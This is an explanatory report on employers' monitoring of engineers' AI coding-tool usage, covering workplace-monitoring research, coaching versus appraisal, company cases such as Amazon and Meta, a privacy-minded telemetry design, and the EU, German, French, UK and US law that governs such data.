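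A survey of 257 call-centre workers had similar results. Those who thought the monitoring was for development rather than control felt they were treated with more respect. Timely, specific and constructive feedback made no clear difference to how respectfully workers felt they were treated. Workers whose employer had explained the monitoring also thought the employer communicated more fairly.

Surveys like these can't show that a dashboard's perceived purpose caused workers' attitudes toward it. Two people with the same dashboard may disagree about what it is for because one trusts their manager and the other has watched a colleague lose a promotion over a low score. If trust shapes both the perceived purpose and the attitude, an employer won't improve attitudes just by calling the dashboard a coaching tool.

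Ravid and colleagues compared monitoring by how much employees knew about it. Employees who knew more tended to be more satisfied (0.38) and to feel more supported by their employer (0.37), but they were not reliably less likely to see the monitoring as an invasion of privacy. Giving employees some control over how and when they were monitored did reduce that feeling, though only slightly. An engineer who gets a clear email saying that managers will read her prompts may appreciate the honesty but still feel that the practice invades her privacy.

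More invasive monitoring was correlated with worse attitudes and worse performance (−0.22 for performance). Monitoring counted as more invasive if it recorded more kinds of activity, singled out individuals, or left people with less control. Only six samples measured performance, and the range of uncertainty for that estimate runs from −0.42 to just below zero.

HCAMag's *Is it worth it?* describes a report on monitoring software that found workers had better experiences when the employer explained the monitoring clearly, limited it and aimed it at safety. Thiel and colleagues cite a survey in which explaining the scope and purpose of monitoring raised employees' acceptance of it by about 70 percent. However, Ravid and colleagues found no clear link between transparency and performance.

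### Engineers whose AI use is tracked

The older research is narrow, and half of the studies Siegel and colleagues pooled took place in or before 2009. Call centres can measure call length and whether agents followed the script, and both are fairly close to the job itself. Counts of an engineer's tokens or messages are much further from the job, so engineers may feel that monitoring is less fair even when it is no more intrusive. But engineers have worked for years with systems that record every change they make and who made it, so they may barely notice another record unless a manager starts to use it.

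Workers' responses probably also depend on the kind of AI data collected. Ravid and colleagues distinguish monitoring of a person's tasks from monitoring of their location or body, and regard monitoring of private thoughts and feelings as the most invasive. A daily token total is task data. A transcript of prompts is closer to thoughts, because people ask AI models questions they would be embarrassed to ask a colleague. However, the researchers found no significant difference in attitudes between monitoring of tasks and monitoring of the person, and few of their studies covered thoughts or feelings.

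Workers may also dislike continuous monitoring more than periodic monitoring. Their attitudes were worse under the continuous kind (−0.22 versus zero), but this difference was not statistically significant either. The Salesforce engineer whose computer displayed their AI spending every 15 minutes was under something close to continuous monitoring.

The worries that Microsoft and Amazon staff described to reporters fit the general findings on stress. Amazon staff worried even though the company had told them that token counts would not affect reviews. If that is typical, an employer can't remove the worry by promising not to use the data. But it may not be typical, because journalists were looking for stories about padding, and people who had no complaint about the dashboard had little reason to contact them.

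*It's Always a Losing Game* (2024) used Reddit posts to study how workers in many industries understand and resist surveillance technology. Anonymous posts can reveal tactics that people would hide from an employer's survey, but they can't show how common those tactics are, since people are more likely to write about surveillance when it angers them.

A company that wants to know what its engineers think could start with the method JetBrains used for its survey on AI tools. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the survey was anonymous, offered no reward and specifically invited colleagues who were sceptical of AI. Even so, only 412 people answered, or 15.8 percent of employees. They reported which tools they had used and how many hours they had saved or lost by using them.

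A survey about tracking would need the same anonymity. It would probably have more trouble with missing answers, because the engineers who most distrust the company's data collection are the least likely to respond. It should also ask separately about token totals, named rankings and prompt text, since an engineer may accept one and object to another.

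## What separates coaching from monitoring when the data are the same?

Heil (2026), in *Can My Boss See This?*, reports that people in Copilot workshops often ask whether their boss can see what they do with it, and that those who ask are rarely hiding anything dishonest. An engineer can't get the answer from the dashboard's name, because UKG's coaching chart and Salesforce's minimum spend rely on much the same records. An engineer can learn more from the arrangements around the records, and can find out most of those by asking.

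### What an engineer can check

| Arrangement | Coaching use | Monitoring use | How to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the data | The engineer, and a helper without power over their pay | The line manager, senior leaders, human resources | Ask which roles have access |
| Unit | One person in private, or the whole team | Each person beside their colleagues | See whether any screen lists names |
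| Content | Session text that the engineer chooses to share, or a few habits | Counts and ranks, sometimes with prompt text | Ask which records the company collects |
| Storage | A few weeks | At least until the next annual review | Ask when the company deletes named records |
| The engineer's view | The same screen as the coach | Less than the manager sees, or nothing | Ask the manager to share their screen |
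| Reviews | May not draw on the data | May draw on the data | Read the guidance for appraisers |
| Changes to the rules | Need the engineers' agreement | Management decides alone | See whether the rules are in an agreement or a memo |

Most real dashboards combine features from both columns. Collecting prompt text is a poor sign of whether an employer intends to coach or monitor, because a coach needs the text more than an appraiser does. Nobody could have helped the Intercom interns without reading their instruction to the agent, but a manager can rank a department by token totals alone. Who opened the session and whether the engineer picked it matter more.

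How long the data are kept is a better clue to whether a dashboard is for coaching or monitoring. Claude Code's private report covers 30 days and Anthropic's smart reports cover up to 28, so about a month of data is evidently enough for coaching. An employer that keeps named records for a year must want them for something else, which may be an annual review but could also be a budget or an audit.

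It also matters whether the engineer sees the same screen as the manager, because usage figures are often wrong about individuals. An engineer who works part-time or has switched off telemetry can look idle. The engineer is the only person who could spot such a mistake, and can't do so if only the manager sees the chart.

### One engineer's month, read twice

Suppose a manager opens last month's record for an engineer called Ines. The month had 22 working days.

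| Ines's record | Typical for her team | A coach asks Ines | An appraiser asks about Ines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI on 12 days | 19 days | What did you work on during the other ten days? | Why does she use it less than her colleagues? |
| Accepted 68 percent of the agent's edits | 90 percent | What was wrong with the ones you rejected? | Is she resisting the tool or using it badly? |
| Merged 4 pull requests | 9 | Which of your work doesn't appear here? | Did she deliver enough? |
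| Spent $900, including $500 in one five-hour session | $400 | Can we go through that session together? | Did the company get its money's worth? |

Ines spent part of the month on call, fixing faults in the live service by hand, and the rest repairing an old module that handles refunds. During the five-hour session, the agent kept proposing fixes that would have rounded customers' refunds incorrectly, and Ines was right to reject them. But she let the agent go on for three hours too long because she didn't understand the refund rules and hoped it would figure them out.

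A coach who hears all this can ask a colleague who knows the refund rules to spend an hour explaining them to Ines, and the team can write the rules down as a skill for the agent. Ines's low acceptance rate needs no correction, because it came from careful checking.

An appraiser could ask the same friendly questions, but Ines would have a reason to give an incomplete answer. She would mention the on-call work and the bad fixes. She probably wouldn't mention that she didn't understand the refund rules. That admission would help a coach most, but an appraiser could use it to justify a lower rating, which could cost her money.

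The appraisal would also change next month's record. Ines could improve all her figures without learning how refunds work if she opened the tool every morning, accepted the agent's edits and then deleted them, and split each change into two pull requests.

Ines's employer has to judge her work somehow, and her ignorance of the refund rules would be a fair concern if she had been responsible for them for three years. But colleagues' reviews and the module's history would show that better than her token spending does.

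### Why staff doubt promises about reviews

Some Amazon staff were in a position like Ines's when they doubted the company's promise to leave token use out of reviews. One described "so much pressure" to use the tools, according to Roytburg. They had some reason for doubt, because Amazon's Ring business had already tied promotions to AI use (Lazarus, 2025, *If Amazon Ring staff want a promotion*).

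Such a promise is hard to believe even when a company means it. An engineer who gets a disappointing rating in December can't tell whether a chart the manager saw in March affected it, and the manager may not know either. A company can forbid managers to cite the figure, but a manager who has seen an engineer at the bottom of a chart can't forget it, and may notice that person's mistakes more than other people's. A manager who does ignore the chart gets little credit because nobody can tell.

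In October 2026 Amazon gave its engineers new guidance on AI. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) calls token use and adoption rates "deeply flawed" because they are disconnected from what matters, but adds that they correlate well with results that do matter. Under the guidance, engineers who find that AI doesn't help their work should explain why to their managers, and Terkowitz calls this "a finding, not a failing". Terkowitz still considers it appropriate to use the metrics "with care and judgement" when thinking about careers and an organisation's performance.

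In its guidance, Amazon asks managers to look at the 10th percentile of AI adoption to learn why use is low, and at the 90th to see whether heavy use produces more work. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*, takes this to mean individual engineers within a team, while Tilo (2026), in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*, takes the low end to mean whole teams. Under either reading, some engineers or teams will always be in the bottom tenth. If Amazon compared 40 teams, four would be there even if every engineer used AI daily. Tilo also points out that the guidance leaves open whether formal reviews and promotion decisions use the metrics.

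Neely (2026), an adviser on AI governance, sums up the mixed message in the critique *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)*: "Negative findings are welcomed, and opt-outs are counted." An engineer who reports that AI doesn't help may therefore end up among the low users managers are watching. Neely expects engineers to share such findings only in private, which would give the company's leaders too favorable a view of the tools.

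Meta shows how quickly management can change the rules. Earlier in 2026 it required engineers to use AI and included token use among the hundreds of measures that its performance system tracked. 龙 reports in *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准，“刷Token”行为被明确否定*, for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, that two executives told engineers on 1 September that the company would not judge their impact by token counts or adoption dashboards, and that managers should look at the quality, speed and difficulty of the work. By then AI agents had a part in 93 percent of Meta's code changes, so managers would have learned little from counting who used them. Pearl (2026) reports in *Meta Is Reportedly Sending Mixed Messages to Employees on Tokenmaxxing* that some employees were relieved. But neither report suggests that Meta would need its engineers' consent to bring the old rule back.

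### Making a promise easier to believe

Coaches without appraisal power would solve the problem of the manager who can't forget. Someone from another team could see Ines's record and help her, while her manager saw only her work. This takes up a good engineer's time, and the coach will know less about the refund module than Ines's own team does. It also fails if the manager casually asks the coach how Ines is getting on, or if the coach becomes her manager next year. Small companies may not have anyone suitable.

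With **self-view by default**, engineers see their own figures and decide whether to show them to anyone. OpenAI's Personal Analytics plugin works this way for engineers, but company administrators can still see usage by name. However, the people who most need help may never look at their figures. Sharing can also stop being voluntary, because once most of a team brings figures to appraisal meetings, a colleague who doesn't may seem to have something to hide.

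Showing only team totals would keep individuals off the screen, but totals can mislead. If seven engineers spend $200 each and the eighth spends $3,000, the team's average is $550, which describes none of them. The manager can't tell who needs help, but on a small team can often guess who spent the $3,000. OpenAI's plugin requires at least five active users for comparisons, which reduces the guessing but doesn't remove it.

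**Written limits on use** could state who may see the data, what they may use it for and when it will be deleted. An engineer could then cite them if a manager quoted a token count in a review. But engineers can't complain about a breach they don't know about. The log of revealed names in Anthropic's smart reports partly addresses this, but only if somebody independent reads it. An employer can also usually rewrite its own policy, unless the law or an agreement with staff prevents it.

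Honeycomb, which sells software for finding faults in computer systems, avoided most of these problems by asking people instead of counting. When its founders encouraged staff to try to double their impact with AI within a year, engineers first asked how the company would measure that. In LeadDev's *Tokenmaxxing and the search for AI metrics that matter* (2026), Emily Nakashima, a senior vice president at Honeycomb, says the company relies on engineers' own reports, which match what is visible in their work pretty well, but admits that this requires a lot of trust. METR's trial, in which developers misjudged their own speed, is another reason to be cautious about self-reports.

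Self-reporting therefore suits the companies that need it least. LeadDev observes that managers turn to data on individuals to justify budgets and staffing when trust is low, and it attributes token leaderboards to the same habit.

A company can also stop using a metric once it has served its purpose. Angie Jones, a former vice president of engineering at the payments company Block, told LeadDev that token counts helped track early adoption. Jones dropped them once adoption was clear, because they didn't measure productivity.

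### Should a manager see each person's figures?

DORA and UKG disagree about what separates coaching from monitoring. Conaway at DORA considers individual scores harmful and would replace them with team figures. Newton at UKG wanted the data to reach "the people closest to the work", meaning managers, and told Engineering Enablement that UKG's chart is "a conversation starter, not a performance management system".

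Conaway objects in part that activity figures lack context, and Newton has a reasonable answer. A manager can get that context by asking a heavy user with flat throughput what they are working on. With only team totals, the manager wouldn't know whom to ask.

Conaway's other objection is that engineers who worry about their reviews feel stressed and game the numbers. UKG's answer to this, clear communication, is weaker. By the checks above, UKG's chart has several features of monitoring. It shows named individuals side by side to managers, who normally write reviews. Newton doesn't say whether engineers can open the same chart, or whether a written rule keeps it out of reviews.

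The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because Conaway values per-person data as a way to find mentors and accepts that even a dashboard open to the whole company can be useful if its owners introduce it responsibly. The experiment with truck drivers suggests that comparing identifiable people has effects of its own, since posted scores changed how drivers drove only when the scores carried names. A private figure that Ines discusses with a coach avoids that comparison, while UKG's chart lets at least the manager make it.

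Neither side has tested its position. Conaway relies largely on other people's reports of what happened at companies with leaderboards, and Newton relies largely on UKG's own results. Until someone runs a trial, the safer choice is to show each engineer's figures only to that engineer and a coach who has no power over the engineer's pay, and to show everyone else team figures. Managers lose little under this arrangement because they can still see their engineers' work.

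### Why employers keep names for costs and security

A company that didn't want to use usage data to coach or appraise anyone would probably still keep some of it under employees' names, partly because of what AI use costs. Individual subscribers to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models pay between $10 and $200 a month and lose access when they reach their limit, but large companies pay for their workers' tokens on top of subscription fees, according to The Star's *Tech workers maxed out their AI use* (2026). Newton says that UKG's need for visibility became more urgent when it moved to this kind of pricing, because "the meter is always running". Osmonbekov cites an Axios report that one unnamed company accidentally spent $500 million on Claude in a month after it failed to limit employees' usage.

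*Coding Agent Insights* describes AWS dashboards that break down the use and cost of Codex, Claude Code and Copilot by department, team, cost centre and user. Some uses of this data don't require names. An accountant charging a department for its tokens needs only the department's total. Someone stopping an agent that has been running all night needs to know whose it is, but only until it has been stopped. Neither task requires a year's history of each engineer's spending.

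Security staff need more detailed records and need to keep them longer. If an agent deletes a customer database or an engineer pastes a password into a prompt, investigators have to find out who was involved and what the agent did. Niemi describes how the software company Elastic collects records from Claude Code and Cowork, another Anthropic product. Both programs run on employees' computers and send records to a gateway on the information security team's systems. Anthropic lets administrators configure this kind of export for all users at once, so it doesn't depend on each engineer's choice.

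A company with these needs has to keep some personal records, but it can promise to store them separately, with the security log open only to investigators and the cost alerts only to whoever manages the budget. An engineer's manager would then need a specific reason to see either.

### How data drift from one purpose to another

Separate storage matters because collecting data takes most of the effort, and reusing them takes almost none. A manager who is preparing a review and already has a spending chart will be tempted to look at it. This drift of purpose can happen without anyone planning it. In an older example from LeadDev, companies used DORA's delivery measures, which describe how well a team releases software, as scorecards for individuals.

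Some products make it easier to drift from coaching into monitoring. OpenAI's *How to connect AI usage to business value* (2026) describes an administrators' console that shows usage, cost, the tasks people use AI for and the results. OpenAI recommends it for understanding spending, finding teams that need training and linking AI use to business outcomes. These are legitimate aims, but an administrator who opens the console to check spending will also see data that could be used in an appraisal.

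The most serious allegation of drift concerns layoffs at Meta. In July 2026, 26 employees sued the company over its decision to lay off 8,000 people, about a tenth of its workforce. They claim that Meta chose whom to dismiss using token-usage dashboards, keystroke data and algorithm-assisted performance rankings, among other things (Ortutay and Olson, 2026, *26 Meta employees sue*). All 26 had taken medical, parental or family leave, and they argue that nobody can build up such scores while on protected leave.

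An engineer who uses 100 million tokens a month and takes eight months of parental leave will use 400 million that year, while a colleague who works at the same rate without leave will use 1.2 billion. A list sorted by annual total will put the engineer who took leave near the bottom.

Meta says the claims lack merit and "are not based on facts", and that people, not AI, made and still make its decisions about staff. Those people could have seen token counts when they decided, so a court would have to establish what they saw.

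Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* describes a programme in which Meta also monitored employees' computers, apparently to gather data for training AI models. Meta later paused it. It is unclear from news reports whether the keystroke data in the lawsuit came from this programme. Pearl reports that some employees cited the programme as a reason to be wary when Meta encouraged them to try its new AI agent. Drift, or the fear of it, can therefore make people avoid the tools that a company wants them to learn.

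### A pipeline that enforces its purpose

A company can reduce drift by never storing what its purpose doesn't require. Tine Staric, who gave a development team Claude Code and GitHub Copilot along with shared plugins, skills and agents, built a system like this in October 2026. Tech Adventures in Business Central's *“Dev X used 200k tokens with Opus” is not telemetry* (2026), a post on Staric's blog, explains how it works:

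1. **Start from questions.** Staric wanted to know which of the shared tools people used, which ones they had installed but never touched, what each repository and AI model cost, and whether connections were failing.
2. **Switch off the text.** Prompts and the AI's responses never leave the engineer's machine for this system.
3. **Keep only listed events.** The remaining records go to a collector, a small program between the engineers' machines and the database. It keeps the events that answer the questions, such as "a plugin loaded" or "someone used a skill", and drops the rest. Staric deliberately drops lines of code, commits, pull requests and the approvals engineers give the agent, so that nobody mistakes the dashboard for "a productivity score".
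4. **Delete stray content.** Claude Code reveals the names of the team's own plugins only under a setting that also sends details such as the commands the agent ran. The collector removes these before it stores anything. To test this, Staric planted marker text in a command and a database-style query, and found no trace of it in the output.
5. **Replace the email address.** The collector joins the address to a secret value, called a salt, calculates a hash of the two together, and stores the first 16 characters. Copilot's records already carry a code instead of a name.
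6. **Restrict access.** Only some people can open the database, and Staric advises telling everyone what it is for.

The salt fixes the weakness in Intercom's method, because someone who has a staff list but not the salt would calculate the wrong codes. Staric can still count people, since Ines's address always produces the same code. If the database shows that eight out of ten engineers have a plugin and nobody has used it, Staric's remedy is a better description or a demonstration for the team, neither of which requires knowing who the eight are.

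The design's main strength is that engineers don't have to trust the manager's restraint. If a new director asks next spring for everyone's acceptance rates since October, this database can't supply them, because the collector discarded them. A product from the software company Harness uses telemetry from the same kinds of tools to do nearly the opposite. Its agent runs on each developer's computer, links the AI records with the developer's Git activity, and sends them to a dashboard where engineering leaders can see adoption, token spending and the AI's contribution to commits.

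Whoever controls Staric's collector can read the salt and work out the codes again, a limit Staric acknowledges by calling the stored data personal data. On a team of ten, a manager may recognise the one person who worked on an expensive repository. The pipeline also can't support individual coaching, since it wouldn't show that Ines's agent spent three hours on bad fixes.

Staric's pipeline controls only the company's own copy of the usage data. Anthropic and GitHub still keep their own figures, and an administrator can see each person's usage by name in the vendor's dashboard. An employer that adopted the pipeline but left those dashboards open to managers would do little to stop them from seeing individual engineers' usage.

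An administrator could change the list of permitted events in a minute by editing a configuration file, although the change would affect only future records. One remedy is to keep the file in a repository that all engineers can read and to require one of them to approve every change. Anyone who wanted to start collecting acceptance rates would then have to open a pull request and explain why.

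## What does the law allow employers to do with the data?

A company can usually drop its own limits on usage data later, but not the limits set by law, which differ greatly between countries. In the European Union, an employer has to justify recording how each engineer uses AI, and may have to give a further justification before using the records for another purpose. In most of the United States, an employer can record this data and reuse it for other purposes without asking anyone's permission.

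### Consent and changes of purpose in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any information about an identifiable person, including pseudonymised records. An employer needs a legal ground to collect such data, and consent is rarely a good one at work. People must be able to refuse consent without suffering for it and to withdraw it at any time. An engineer who has to tick a box before she can use Claude Code, for example, has no real choice. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, advised in 2020 that employees are unlikely to feel free to refuse their employer.

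Consent can still work for something optional. Under German law, it is more likely to be valid if the employee benefits or shares the employer's aim, so it might be valid when an engineer picks one session to review with a coach. For a dashboard that covers a whole department, employers usually rely on their "legitimate interests" instead. They have to show that they need the data for a genuine aim and that the engineers' interests don't outweigh it.

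Under the GDPR's purpose limitation rule, employers must also collect data for specified purposes and not reuse them in ways incompatible with those purposes. Article 6(4) lists the factors for judging compatibility: the link between the old and new purposes, the context in which the employer collected the data, how sensitive they are, the consequences for the person, and any safeguards.

Suppose Ines showed a coach her five-hour session with the agent, and her manager now wants to quote it in her annual review. That reuse is probably unlawful. The two purposes are linked, since both concern her work, but Ines shared the session for coaching, it reveals that she didn't understand the refund rules, the review could cost her money, and her name isn't hidden.

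Purpose limitation gives much less protection if the employer announces from the start that it will use the data for both coaching and appraisal. The employer would still have to show that it needs each record for the appraisal, which is hard to do for a token count. Ines can also find out what her manager has by asking for a copy of her data, which the employer must normally provide within a month.

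The GDPR requires a written impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. The assessment describes the processing, tests whether it is necessary, and sets out the risks and the measures against them. The regulators' guidelines list nine signs of high risk and advise that two are usually enough to require an assessment. A dashboard that tracks named engineers has at least two, because it monitors people systematically and because employees count as vulnerable in relation to their employer. The guidelines give the monitoring of employees' workstations and internet activity as an example of processing likely to require an assessment.

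### Which dashboards the AI Act treats as high-risk

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems. Under Annex III, these include AI systems intended to make decisions about promotion or dismissal, or to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. No court has yet applied this to a dashboard for AI coding tools.

| Dashboard | Likely status |
|---|---|
| Adds up tokens or sorts people by spending | Not an AI system, because it only follows rules that people wrote |
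| Uses AI to summarise a team's obstacles, for coaching only | Not high-risk while the employer keeps to that purpose |
| Uses AI to score each engineer's work or prompts for a manager's appraisal | High-risk |

The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not those that profile people, and profiling includes automatically evaluating someone's performance at work. A chart like UKG's, which uses an AI model to rate the complexity of each person's work, would be hard to exempt if managers in the EU used it in reviews.

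An employer can also make a system high-risk by changing its purpose. A company that used Anthropic's smart reports to evaluate individuals, against Anthropic's instructions, could take on the provider's legal duties, such as risk management and technical documentation. These duties are much heavier than an ordinary user's.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. For the systems in Annex III, they will now apply from 2 December 2027, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. Employers will then have to tell affected workers and their representatives before they use a high-risk system at work, and make sure a competent person oversees it. The GDPR applies in the meantime.

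### Germany: the works council has to agree

In Germany, employees can elect a works council to represent them. Under section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement before it introduces technical devices "intended" to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The courts have long read "intended" as "objectively suited", so an employer that buys Copilot only to speed up coding still needs the council's agreement if the tool records what each engineer does. If only intention counted, an employer could avoid the rule by saying it had no plans to look at the data.

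The Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) applied this reading broadly in *Mitbestimmung bei Einrichtung und Betrieb einer Facebookseite* (2016). The employer, which ran blood donation services, had set up a Facebook marketing page where visitors could post comments, including about named staff. The court ruled that this made the page a monitoring device, so the employer needed the works council's agreement to offer the comment function.

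A Hamburg labour court reached the opposite result on ChatGPT in January 2024. The works council wanted to stop a company from letting staff use it, but the staff used private accounts through a browser, and the employer couldn't see who used the tool or for how long. The reasoning suggests that the result could be different for a company account with an administrators' dashboard.

Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), a law firm's overview, lists several other rights that usage data could trigger:

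| What the employer does | Section of the Act | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Sets clear rules on how staff use AI tools | 87(1) no. 1 | Agreement |
| Adopts AI-based principles for appraising staff | 94(2) | Agreement |
| Uses AI to help choose whom to make redundant | 95 | Agreement on the selection guidelines |
| Plans to introduce an AI system | 90 | Early information and consultation |

A company that skips these steps risks an injunction that stops the rollout or suspends a tool already in use. The works council can't block a tool forever, because if the two sides can't agree on a matter that needs agreement, a conciliation committee with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair decides. These rights don't apply in workplaces without a works council, although a council elected later can demand a say over systems already in place.

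The two sides usually write their terms into a works agreement. Grasy, in *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a guide for works councils published by the metalworkers' union IG Metall, lists the usual ways to restrict an IT system. A company and its works council could apply them to an AI coding tool like this:

- **A list of permitted data** could include each team's tokens and cost, but leave out each person's accepted lines and acceptance rate.
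- **Roles and permissions** could let two administrators open the vendor's console and keep line managers out.
- **Limits on interfaces** could stop the company from sending named records to a platform that managers use for performance reviews.
- **A ban with exceptions** could forbid every analysis that the agreement does not expressly allow, so that a new leaderboard would need fresh talks.

Grasy considers these tools important but no longer sufficient for AI, whose behaviour is harder to predict and explain. HUMAINE's *Kommentierte Muster-Betriebsvereinbarung KI*, an annotated model agreement from Ruhr University Bochum, has a separate clause that protects staff from having their performance and behaviour monitored.

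A works council's agreement doesn't make every kind of monitoring lawful. In *1 ABR 46/15* (2017), Germany's Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) examined rules for "workload statistics" at an insurance company. Software would have permanently recorded, stored and analysed the individual steps of employees' work throughout their working day. The court ruled that this seriously intruded on their personal rights and that the employer's interests did not justify it. A monthly token total per person is much less intrusive, since engineers do a lot of work without AI. A system that logged every prompt, edit and pause of someone who works with agents all day would come close to what the court rejected.

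The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2024 that works agreements must also comply with the GDPR. CMS's *EuGH* describes the case, in which a company tested the personnel software Workday by copying staff data to its parent company's server in the United States. A works agreement allowed the test, but an employee complained that the company had also sent his pay details, social security number and tax number, which the agreement didn't cover. The Federal Labour Court awarded him €200 in 2025 for losing control of his data. An award that small won't deter a large employer unless many people claim it.

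The German rules may change. Covington expected reforms that would make it easier and faster for employers to introduce AI. In November 2026, Schulze (2026) reported in *Koalitionsvereinbarung vor Umsetzung* that the labour minister had drafted a bill to strengthen co-determination, the employees' right to a say in such decisions. The following month, *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026) reported that the main union and employers' federations had agreed on AI's opportunities for the economy, but not on the role of co-determination.

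### France: Amazon's warehouse scanners

The nearest precedent on detailed productivity figures comes from Amazon's French warehouses. Workers there use handheld scanners to record each item they move, and Amazon measured each person's speed, quality and inactivity. In December 2023 the French data protection regulator, the CNIL, fined the company €32 million.

According to the CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024), three indicators were unlawful. One flagged an item scanned less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one, because rushing can cause mistakes. Another flagged scanners idle for ten minutes or more, and the third flagged interruptions of one to ten minutes. The CNIL objected that workers might have to explain every pause.

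The CNIL also objected that Amazon kept every figure for every worker for 31 days. Amazon used the figures partly to coach people, but the CNIL found that a supervisor could use live data and a selection of weekly totals to see who needed help. It also considered weekly statistics per person sufficient for appraisal and training.

Amazon appealed to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which cut the fine to €15 million on 23 December 2025. *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026), ACA-Europe's digest of decisions by Europe's highest courts, reports that the Conseil d'État found the indicators lawful because they did not go further than Amazon's legitimate interests required or intrude too much on workers' privacy and working conditions. But it agreed with the CNIL that Amazon should not have kept all of them for 31 days for a mixture of purposes.

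How the ruling applies to software depends on the details of Amazon's three indicators. PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* explains that the speed indicator covered only one type of task and was meant to catch storage errors, not to make people work faster. The idle-time indicator ignored pauses shorter than ten minutes. The court interpreted the third indicator more narrowly than the CNIL had, as a check on the minutes just before and after scheduled breaks.

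An employer could cite the ruling to defend figures on individual engineers, since the court accepted much finer ones. It would still have to show what each figure is for. A scan made too soon may mean a misplaced item, but a low token count doesn't show that anything has gone wrong. Amazon lost on 31-day storage because it couldn't show why it needed each indicator for that long, so the ruling doesn't ban all storage for that period. A company that keeps a year of named usage data would have to justify keeping it about twelve times as long.

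### United Kingdom: the regulator's guidance

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. Its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, published guidance on monitoring workers in October 2023. Employers must have a legal ground, tell workers what they monitor and why, and choose the least intrusive way to achieve their aim. The regulator considers consent usually inappropriate as a ground because employers have more power than workers. It advises employers to consult workers or their representatives before monitoring starts, and to carry out an impact assessment even where the law doesn't require one.

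British employers don't need anyone's agreement in the way German ones do. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also relaxed the rules on decisions that software makes alone, but people can still contest such a decision and ask for a human to review it. These rules do little for an engineer whose manager reads a dashboard and then decides, because a person made the decision.

### United States: few limits, and mostly on notice

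No general federal law requires private employers to get consent before they record how staff use company software. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 restricts intercepting messages, but with exceptions for consent and for companies that provide the system. An employer that pays for the AI account and states in its computer policy that it monitors use can usually read the prompts. Labour law forbids employers to spy on union organising, and those with a recognised union generally have to bargain before they introduce new monitoring that could lead to discipline.

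Since May 2022, New York has required private employers that monitor email, phone calls or internet use to tell new employees in writing, get them to acknowledge the notice, and post it where staff can see it. The law's wording is broad enough that it probably covers prompts sent to an online AI tool. Acknowledging the notice doesn't count as consent, and the law gives employees no right to refuse the monitoring. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and the maximum penalty is $500 for a first offence, $1,000 for a second and $3,000 for each later one.

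In 2025 California's legislature passed SB 7, the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have stopped employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. It would also have required them to tell workers about such systems. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, objecting that its notice rules were too broad. The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, introduced a revised version, SB 947, in 2026.

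California's agencies have already adopted their own rules, which don't depend on that bill. Larger businesses must already give employees a copy of their personal data on request. From 1 January 2027, they must also give notice, and in some cases a way to opt out, if they use technology to replace or largely replace human judgement on matters such as pay, promotion or dismissal. This rule doesn't apply if a manager understands the figures, weighs other information and can overrule the system.

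Since October 2025, separate anti-discrimination rules in California have required employers to keep data for four years if it comes from automated systems that help them make employment decisions. The rules are meant to help workers prove discrimination. A company with offices in Paris and San Francisco could therefore have to delete the same kind of records in Paris that it must keep in San Francisco.

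### A dismissal that cites coaching data

Suppose Ines's manager goes further than the annual review and dismisses her. The letter cites the session she showed her coach and the low number of pull requests she merged that month.

In Germany, an employer must consult the works council, if there is one, before dismissing someone, or the dismissal is void. If Ines has worked there for more than six months and the company has more than ten employees, it also needs a legally accepted reason to dismiss her. The Federal Labour Court has held since 2003 that output more than a third below average over a long period can be such a reason, but employees only have to work as well as they can. Ines merged less than half as many pull requests as her colleagues, but only for a month, and she was on call for part of it. One session in which she misunderstood the refund rules would more likely justify training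 or a formal warning than dismissal.

Ines could also argue that the court should ignore the session. The strongest precedent for her concerns a web developer whose employer had secretly installed a keylogger, a program that records every keystroke. He admitted to some private work, but the Federal Labour Court threw out his dismissal in 2017 because it refused to use the recordings. ITM, a research institute in Münster, reads the ruling as banning secret keyloggers even where the employer suspects too much private use. Covert surveillance can be lawful when an employer suspects a crime, and the same court's *2 AZR 395/15* (2016) requires only an initial suspicion that goes beyond vague hints, but not knowing the refund rules isn't a crime.

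Ines's case is weaker in one respect, because nobody recorded her secretly. In 2023 the same court let an employer use open video recordings of deliberate misconduct even if the employer had broken data protection rules. It also held that an employer and works council can't ban evidence from court by agreement. So a works agreement that keeps coaching data out of dismissals would not bind the judge, though the works council could go to court to enforce it against the employer. Ines did nothing deliberately wrong, so a judge would have less reason to admit the session. She has three weeks to sue. If she wins she keeps her job, although many such cases end in a settlement.

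If Ines worked in Texas, the company could dismiss her without giving a reason. Most American workers are employed at will, so either side can end the job at any time unless the reason is illegal. To challenge her dismissal, she would need to show, for example, that the company had used the figures as a cover for discrimination or had punished her for taking protected leave, as the former Meta employees allege. A written promise to keep coaching data out of personnel decisions might help her in some states, but employers commonly state in their handbooks that nothing in them is a contract. In New York, she could point out that the company had never told her about the monitoring. The state could then fine the company up to $500, but the fine would not get her job back.
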